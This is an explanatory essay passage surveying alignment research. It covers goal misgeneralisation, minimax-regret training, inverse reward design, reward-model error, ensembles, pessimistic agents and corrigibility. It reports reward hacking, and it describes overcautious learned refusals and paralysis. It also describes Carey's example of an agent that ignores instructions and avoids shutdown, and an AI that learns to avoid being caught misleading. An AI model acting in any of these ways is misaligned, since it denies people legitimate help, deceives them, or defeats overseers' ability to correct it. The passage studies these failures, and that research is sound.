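Agents that learn by trial and error face the same ambiguity. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In nearly all the training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward. When the cheese is elsewhere, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner still navigates the maze skilfully, but it goes to the corner instead of the cheese.

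Standard training maximises the average reward over the training mazes. According to the paper's first theorem, this permits the wrong goal if mazes that separate the two goals are rare enough. Suppose these mazes make up a share α of the training mazes, and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is no greater than ε, some policy that meets this condition pursues the corner perfectly in deployment. For example, with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.02, a corner-seeking mouse's average reward in training is at most 0.01 below the best possible. If 90 per cent of the mazes in deployment have the cheese away from the corner, and the mouse never reaches the cheese in those mazes, the shortfall is 0.9.

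The second theorem concerns training that minimises the worst-case expected regret instead. An adversary picks the mazes in which the current policy has the most regret, and the agent trains on those. The proof is short:

1. The agent can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and its worst-case regret is zero.
2. Training that gets within ε of the best possible worst case therefore ends with a regret of at most ε in every maze.
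3. Whatever mixture of mazes the agent meets later, its expected regret is an average of these figures and can't exceed ε.

A mouse that ignored the cheese could not pass this test, because the adversary would keep moving the cheese away from the corner.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three maze tasks. One was the task with cheese in the corner. In another, the cheese usually sat on a dish, and in the third, the agent collected keys to open chests. The third task's training mazes had few keys and many chests, and its test mazes had the reverse, so an agent that had learned to value keys for themselves would waste time collecting them. They varied the share of separating mazes from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

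Agents given standard training learned the wrong goal in the corner and key tasks until about 10 per cent of the training mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the dish task, 1 per cent was enough. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods produced agents that learned the right goal at 1 per cent, and some did at lower shares. The most advanced method, which could edit mazes and used the highest reward available in each, produced agents that learned the right goal in every task at every share above zero.

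The theorem assumes that training finds a nearly optimal policy against a perfect adversary, but real methods did not achieve this. The weaker adversaries could only replay mazes they had already encountered, so they seldom had very rare ones to replay. Estimating regret was also a problem. In the key task, an editing adversary that had to estimate the best possible reward from past attempts did worse than standard training.

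These experiments give only limited evidence about networks' inductive bias. The theorems describe what a training objective permits, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that they do not model which permitted policy a network will favour. The maze results hint at a simplicity bias. A fixed corner is probably easier for a network to learn than an object that moves, which would explain why standard training needed ten times as many separating mazes in the corner task as in the dish task, where both goals were objects. But nobody measured the complexity of the corner and object goals, and weakness favours neither, since each sends the mouse to a single place.

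Minimax-regret training reduces the effect of the bias by finding cases where the candidate goals differ and training on them, but it needs a reliable reward in those cases. The designers of a maze can always tell whether the mouse has reached the cheese. For the household assistant, an adversary could identify the tariff switch and the useless warranty as the actions where a wrong account would lose the most, but only the owner could say which account is wrong.

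## Which errors each bias makes, and what they cost

When an owner has never judged an action, her assistant may take it when she would have refused, or hold back when she would have approved. Simplicity, weakness and maximum entropy produce these two mistakes in different proportions, so which bias does the least harm depends on how much each mistake harms her.

### The cost of each rule

Suppose a wrong go-ahead causes the owner a loss of 10 and a wrong refusal a loss of 1. An unwanted tariff switch might tie her to a new supplier for a year, while a missed one costs her a few pounds until she hears about the cheaper tariff. Suppose also that the assistant meets each mixed case once, and that each of the four rules is equally likely to be the owner's real one. The table gives the loss from acting on each rule, depending on which rule is true.

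| The assistant acts on | "benefits" is true | "agreed" is true | "both" is true | "either" is true | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "benefits" | 0 | 11 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| "agreed" | 11 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 11 |
| "either" | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| "both" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

For instance, if the assistant acts on "benefits" when the owner's rule is "agreed", it switches her tariff against her wishes, which costs 10, and fails to buy the warranty she wanted, which costs 1.

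With a simplicity bias, the assistant learns "benefits" or "agreed", at an average cost of 5.5. With a weakness bias, the result depends on whether the assistant is learning a list of permitted actions or a list of forbidden ones. It learns "either", the rule with the highest average cost, from the permitted list and "both", the rule with the lowest, from the forbidden list. The choice of list therefore changes the average cost by a factor of ten.

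Maximum entropy gives each mixed case a probability of one half, and a separate calculation determines the decision. Going ahead has an expected cost of ½ × 10 = 5, compared with ½ × 1 = 0.5 for holding back, so the assistant holds back in both cases. Its costs are therefore the same as for "both", 1 on average and 2 at worst.

Now swap the costs, so that a wrong refusal costs 10 and a wrong go-ahead costs 1. This might describe reminders to take medicine, where an unwanted reminder is a nuisance and a missing one is dangerous. "Either" becomes the safest rule, with an average cost of 1 and a worst cost of 2. "Both" becomes the most harmful, at 10 and 20, and the one-feature rules stay at 5.5 and 11. An assistant that has committed to "both" will keep refusing. The probabilistic learner starts going ahead in both cases, although it has learned nothing new about the owner's verdicts, because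 it goes ahead whenever

probability of approval > cost of a wrong go-ahead / (cost of a wrong go-ahead + cost of a wrong refusal).

The threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent, with the original costs, and 1/11, or about 9 per cent, after the swap.

Costs can also differ between the two cases. Suppose the original costs apply to the tariff, but the owner can return an unwanted warranty for a fee of 1, and going without a warranty she wanted costs her 10. A learner at one half then leaves the tariff alone and buys the warranty. It acts as if it believed "agreed", but only because of the costs, and would act differently if the shop stopped accepting returns.

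### Committing to one account

Simplicity does poorly in the table mostly because the learner commits to one rule. The earlier simplicity prior also gave each mixed case a 50 per cent chance of approval. A learner that keeps that whole prior and minimises expected loss will hold back in both cases, as the maximum-entropy learner does.

The learners differ after the next verdict. If the owner objects to the tariff switch, the simplicity prior makes the assistant 95 per cent confident that she wants the warranty. This is above the 91 per cent threshold, so it buys the warranty. If the four rules really were equally likely, the chance that she wants it is only 50 per cent, and buying has an expected cost of 5, compared with 0.5 for holding back. The logistic learner with three pairs of weights is 77 per cent confident and holds back. Keeping a distribution over accounts therefore gives little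 protection if the prior makes the learner overconfident after one more piece of evidence.

The results also depend on knowing the costs. If both mistakes cost 1, every rule has an average cost of 1 and a worst cost of 2, which is the no-free-lunch result again. If the assistant has the costs the wrong way round, it goes ahead in both cases and does as badly as "either". A developer who asks the assistant to minimise expected cost therefore replaces part of the question "what does the owner want?" with "how much does she mind each mistake?", which is often easier to answer. At a probability of one half, the assistant only needs to know which mistake is worse, not by how much.

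The prior matters less as the harms of the two errors become more unequal. Suppose the assistant has good evidence that most owners are permissive, and gives "either" a probability of 70 per cent and the other three rules 10 per cent each. Each mixed case then has an 80 per cent chance of approval, but holding back still has the lower expected harm, at 0.8 against 2. If the other three rules share the remaining probability equally, the assistant should go ahead only when the probability of "either" is above about 86 per cent. If a wrong go-ahead were only twice as harmful as a wrong refusal, 50 per cent would be enough.

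A worst-case loss of 2 is possible only because the example has four rules and holding back always causes a fairly small loss. When any reward function might be the true one, every policy, however cautious, risks at least half the largest possible regret.

### Inverse reward design

Real learners rarely receive a short list of possible rules. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that is given a single reward function and must work out what else its designer might have meant. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she never considered, so the score her function gives lava is accidental.

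The method treats the written reward function as evidence about Alice's wishes. It assumes that

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training),

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. A reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it predict the same written reward, because the training maps contain no lava. Neither gains on the other, and the robot stays uncertain about lava.

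The exact calculation must cover every reward function Alice could have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem. One approximation covers only a sample of these functions. Another uses maximum entropy IRL. For this, the robot works out how it would behave on the training map under Alice's reward function, then proceeds as if it had seen β demonstrations of that behaviour.

A robot that is uncertain about the weight on lava may still cross it if it plans with the average weight. Suppose a short route crosses one patch of lava and is worth 5 plus the weight on lava, while a detour is worth 3. If the plausible weights are −10, 0 and 10, the short route is worth 5 on average, so the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The short route's worst case is −5 and the detour's is 3, so the robot takes the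 detour.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested robots on grids where the training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and lava made up 5 per cent of the test map. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors agreed throughout training, but at test time lava looked like grass to one and like the target to the other. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava feature and received 50 raw measurements for each cell. Robots that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava. Robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it in the simple versions, and usually avoided it when working from the raw measurements. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. Inverse reward design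 faced a harder inference because the behaviour it reasoned about depended on the classifier's labels instead of directly on the measurements.

The two-sensor test has the same structure as the two-feature example, where the method would keep both "benefits" and "agreed" and treat the tariff switch as risky.

Worst-case planning also needs a reference point. Suppose switching the tariff is either 4 better or 4 worse for the owner than leaving it alone. If leaving it alone counts as 0, switching has a worst case of −4, so the assistant leaves the tariff alone. If switching counts as 0, leaving it alone has a worst case of −4, so the assistant switches. Planning with the average avoids this problem because changing the reference point shifts every option's average equally. In the grid experiments, measuring rewards against typical behaviour in training worked best, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues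 expect the right reference point to depend on the situation. For a household assistant, doing nothing is a natural choice, but it is another default that somebody has to choose.

### Why low error can still mean high regret

Developers usually judge a reward model by its error on data like its training data. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low enough average error on such data guarantees low regret after a policy is optimised against the model, but that for any fixed error above zero, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret.

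A small example shows how both statements can be true. Suppose a chatbot has 10,000 possible replies, all equally common in the data. The reward model correctly scores 9,999 of them at 8, but it scores the last one at 90 when its true value is −10. The average error is only 100/10,000 = 0.01, yet a policy that maximises the score gives the bad reply every time and has a regret of 8 − (−10) = 18. To guarantee that no reply's score is wrong by more than 1, the average error would have to be at most 0.0001, and lower still if some replies were rarer.

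Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when training penalises moving away from a reference policy. Suppose the reference policy in the example gives every reply the same probability. With a KL penalty of strength λ = 5, the exponential formula raises the probability of the bad reply from 0.01 per cent to 99.9 per cent. With λ = 20, the probability rises to only 0.6 per cent, but the stronger penalty would also limit any genuine improvement.

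*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, shows that a stand-in reward function that only leaves out some terms of the true one is usually still hackable, meaning that raising its expected total can lower the true total. This is a problem for a bias towards simplicity, which drops preferences that rarely come up. If an assistant's account of a tidy house omits the letters from the owner's late mother, the assistant may throw them away to clear a shelf.

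Testing only the policy trained together with a reward function can hide such errors. McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied learned rewards that failed when used to train a new policy from scratch (*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*). Better accuracy on familiar comparisons may not help much either. Oprea and Bâra (2026) gave reward models extra information about each reply, such as its length and whether it was a refusal (*Preference learning in shades of gray*). This raised the models' scores for identifying preferred replies from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But in their review of earlier work, they warn that such accuracy doesn't ensure good results after optimisation.

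### Ensembles of reward models

Training several reward models and comparing their scores can reveal some of these errors. Developers then need a way to combine the scores. They can take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived all three from one formula:

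effective reward = −λ log(average of exp(−r / λ)).

Here r is the score from each model. The formula describes an adversary who can shift probability towards the low scores but incurs a penalty of λ times the KL divergence. If λ is very large, the adversary can change little, and the result is close to the average. As λ approaches zero, the result approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the result is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2λ. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues use the same λ for the penalty that keeps the policy near its reference, so giving the policy more freedom to move also makes the reward more pessimistic.

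Suppose eight of ten reward models score a reply at 4 and the other two score it at −4. The average is 2.4 and the lowest score is −4.

| λ | Full formula | Average minus variance/2λ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| 0.5 | −3.2 | −9.0 |

At λ = 0.5, the variance rule gives a figure far below the lowest of the ten models' scores, so no weighting of the models could justify it. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as the default for small ensembles, because the exact shape of the distribution is too hard to estimate from a few models. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

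The same paper has an optimistic formula with the signs reversed, which gives an uncertain reply a value above its average score. This formula follows from a standard Bayesian treatment that doesn't account for robustness. The maximum-entropy approach of spreading probability over many reward functions can therefore make an agent cautious, indifferent or reckless, depending on how the agent uses the spread.

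Experiments and proofs give some support to the cautious versions. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a reward function close enough to the true one on the original model's replies still gives good results after optimisation, and uses this to explain why averaging an ensemble helps. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds the lowest-score rule into a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a reward model to give pessimistic scores. Policies trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one, while policies trained on the original reward model without a penalty exploited its errors. This suggests that pessimism about rewards can let a policy move further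 from its starting point.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that a different kind of caution backfired. They trained a language model on comparisons from UltraFeedback with three strengths of penalty for departing from its reference model, then trained it further against an ensemble of three reward models. Their measure of damage from exploiting the ensemble rose from 31.1 with the weakest penalty to 43.0 and then 145.8 with the strongest. This is weak evidence, because three results in random order would rise steadily one time in six. They suggest that cautious training narrows the range of replies, but the three models had almost the same entropy before the second stage. The experiment at least shows that staying close to a reference model in one stage of training need not make the next stage safer.

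### When every member has the same blind spot

Disagreement between reward models reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose each of n models has an error variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5. The error variance of their average is then 0.5 + 0.5/n, which is 0.6 for five models and still 0.505 for a hundred. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise argues that adding judges with related data, architectures and training provides little extra information.

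Optimisation tends to find the shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems, using other models' judgements of its solutions as the reward. The reward rose more smoothly with a group of judges than with one, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. The model had found patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even when the solution was wrong.

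Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examines judges that score a whole class of correct answers slightly too low. The model trained on their scores learned a firm rule against giving such answers, even when it could answer correctly. Using a jury of judges didn't prevent this. An assistant that learned from several such judges could act as if its owner never wants a tariff switch, even if each judge had scored switching only slightly too low.

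A partial remedy is to choose reward models that differed before preference training, which *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* identifies as the condition under which ensembles help most. The differences Christian and colleagues found between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma would be useful here. Ten copies of either model would probably agree about the tariff, but a model that favours freedom and one that favours care may disagree, and the assistant will then know to ask.

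### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, asked what pessimism could guarantee with unlimited computing power. Their agent has a mentor, who may be a person, and it maintains probabilities for many models of the world and of the mentor. At each step it does the following:

1. Rank the world-models by probability and keep the most probable ones until they cover a fixed share of the total, such as 95 per cent.
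2. Find the policy with the best worst-case value among those models.
3. Draw one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and estimate how well the mentor would do.
4. If the mentor's estimated value is higher than the worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case value is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise follow the policy.

In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. In one example, it does better than a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth ½, because it learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

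The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For each such event, the agent's hypotheses include a world that matches the real one until the event occurs and then gives zero reward forever. Both worlds make the same predictions until then, so the evidence can't reduce the imaginary world's probability relative to the real one. If the agent is pessimistic enough to keep considering that world, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent does something else or defers to its mentor. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors use the same imaginary punishment to trap an agent in an arbitrary policy. In the safety theorem, the punishment protects people from surprises, and the agent can avoid getting stuck by deferring to the mentor.

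The chance that the agent ever causes the event before it has happened is at most

(1 − share of probability covered) / (c × w),

where w is the prior probability of the real world and c is the imaginary world's probability divided by the real one's. If w is 0.5 and c is 0.01, limiting the chance to 10 per cent requires the agent to cover 99.95 per cent of the probability. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, provided that it belongs to a class the agent's world-models can detect. "Switching a tariff without the owner's agreement" would qualify, even if she has often switched tariffs herself.

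The guarantee applies only to the first occurrence, so it gives no protection against repeating a mistake that the mentor has already made. It also requires the true world to be among the hypotheses. Nobody can run the general version of the agent, though Cohen and Hutter suggest that practical approximations may keep some of its safety. Their theorem is still a useful description of strong caution, which means treating every new kind of event as potentially disastrous.

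### Caution and paralysis

New events can also be good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

The cost table understates this problem because it treats each case as coming up only once. Suppose tariff offers arrive every month, the owner objects immediately to an unwanted switch, and her answer settles what to do about all later offers. Holding back every time has an expected cost of 0.5 a month, while switching once has a single expected cost of 5, so switching is better if the assistant expects more than ten offers. Asking her once is better than either if the question costs her less than 5 and less than the total cost of holding back. Asking is also a sensible way to learn whether she wants to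 keep her mother's letters, but getting rid of them to see whether she objects is not, because she can't get them back.

An assistant committed to "both" never considers any of this, because it is certain she would refuse. Inverse reward design retains multiple possibilities, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to correcting badly written rewards. Demonstrations can also reduce unnecessary caution. In constraint inference, for example, each safe demonstration shows that something is allowed.

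Armstrong's proposal to add the logarithms of candidate rewards is less cautious than worst-case planning. Suppose one plan scores 9 on one reading of the owner's wishes and 2 on another, while a second plan scores 3 on both. Worst-case planning chooses the second. Adding logarithms gives 2.9 for the first and 2.2 for the second, so it favors the first, accepting a small loss on one reading for a large gain on the other. It still heavily penalizes any plan that scores close to zero on either reading. When the goals are compatible, it may sacrifice little of either. A mouse that can't tell whether it should want the cheese or the corner can collect the cheese on the way to the corner. Armstrong expects that an AI unsure whether its goal is happy people or videos of happy people would produce many of both.

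The option the blend selects depends on where zero is set on the scoring scale. Suppose holding back scores 5 on both readings, and the tariff switch scores 10 on one and 1 on the other. The sum of logarithms is higher for holding back, at 3.2 against 2.3. Adding 100 to every score changes nobody's preferences, but it makes the sum slightly higher for the switch. Comparison data can't determine the zero point, so developers who blend rewards this way have to choose it, just as worst-case planners have to choose a reference point.

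### When the prior excludes the truth

An assistant that considers several possible accounts of its owner's preferences has a reason to ask her questions and follow her instructions, but only if one of those accounts is close to the truth. Research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning relies on this reason. The agent starts out not knowing a person's reward function and learns it by interacting with them. If the person switches the agent off, it treats this as evidence that staying off has a higher reward than continuing. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether this kind of obedience is desirable.

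*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how an error can remove an agent's reason to obey. An agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. A person who knows the risky action's true value tells the agent what to do. In one system out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The agent is still uncertain which, but both values are above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it.

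In 5 per cent of cases, the faulty agent takes the risky action when it is actually worth −50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the expected value is negative whatever the person says. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the agent decides whether to follow it. If the programmers make the agent shut down automatically when told to, the person can order the safe action and shut the agent down if it ignores the order, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if the faulty agent can avoid the situation in which the shutdown instruction works, it will, and the expected value is negative again.

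The two-feature example contains a milder version of this problem. Suppose the owner's real rule is "both", but the assistant's language cannot express it. When she objects to the tariff switch, "agreed" is the only explanation left. The assistant becomes certain that she wants the warranty, so asking her has no value and it buys the warranty. It would still have some reason to ask if a simplicity prior gave "both" a low probability instead of zero.

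One response is to let the agent follow instructions for a trial period and act independently only if its model predicted those instructions well. Carey replies that this fails when the agent can't distinguish two actions whose difference matters to the person. An assistant that records clicking "accept" and agreeing as the same action could predict its owner's behaviour perfectly during the trial and still get her wishes wrong afterwards. Broader priors reduce the risk, but Carey argues that covering everything that could matter would be intractable. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown mechanism that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the agent's prior or reward function is wrong.

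Carey's example shows that uncertainty about preferences can't be the only safeguard. It doesn't show that uncertain agents usually disobey, because it requires a specific error and a very harmful action. Minimax-regret training, which focuses on the cases where a wrong goal loses the most, is no substitute if the designers' own reward contains the sign error.

### How far training should override the prior

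More training can correct a bad prior, but it can also teach an AI the errors in its feedback. Steven Byrnes examined this trade-off in 2025, using a hypothetical AI that learns roughly the way Byrnes thinks brains do. One process learns how the world works, and another adjusts the AI's desires to match a reward function. If the second process goes too far, which Byrnes calls over-sculpting, the AI's desires match even the reward function's mistakes. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval might force people to approve.

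If training stops too soon, the AI's desires are under-sculpted. Which desires it ends up with then depends on which it happened to acquire first, and therefore on its inductive bias and the order of its experiences. Those desires also rest on human concepts such as "helpfulness", which may stop being well defined in new conditions.

The usual argument for stopping training early assumes that a learner picks up the true pattern first, because it is simpler, and the errors later. Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments fit this assumption, since their models generally learned the narrow task before they became misaligned. Byrnes doubts that the goal people want is always the simpler one. "Don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what other people believe, but the second is more directly connected to those people's visible annoyance, so Byrnes expects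 an AI to learn it first. Similarly, an assistant whose owner complains about unrequested tariff switches may first learn to avoid only the switches she would notice, and stopping its training early would then preserve that error.

Byrnes suggests limiting particular changes in desires rather than stopping all of them at once. In Byrnes's account, people learn compassion mainly when others are present, and they don't unlearn it in private, even though harming an absent friend would go unpunished. Someone may also avoid cigarettes so as not to start wanting them. Similarly, a developer could let the owner's considered answers change the assistant's account of her wishes, but give no weight to her silence about actions she never noticed.

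This is more promising than a fixed stopping point because it distinguishes good evidence from bad, but it requires a normative assumption about which evidence is good. Byrnes doesn't claim to have a solution, and says an AI facing an unfamiliar choice might dislike every option and do nothing until less cautious systems displaced it.
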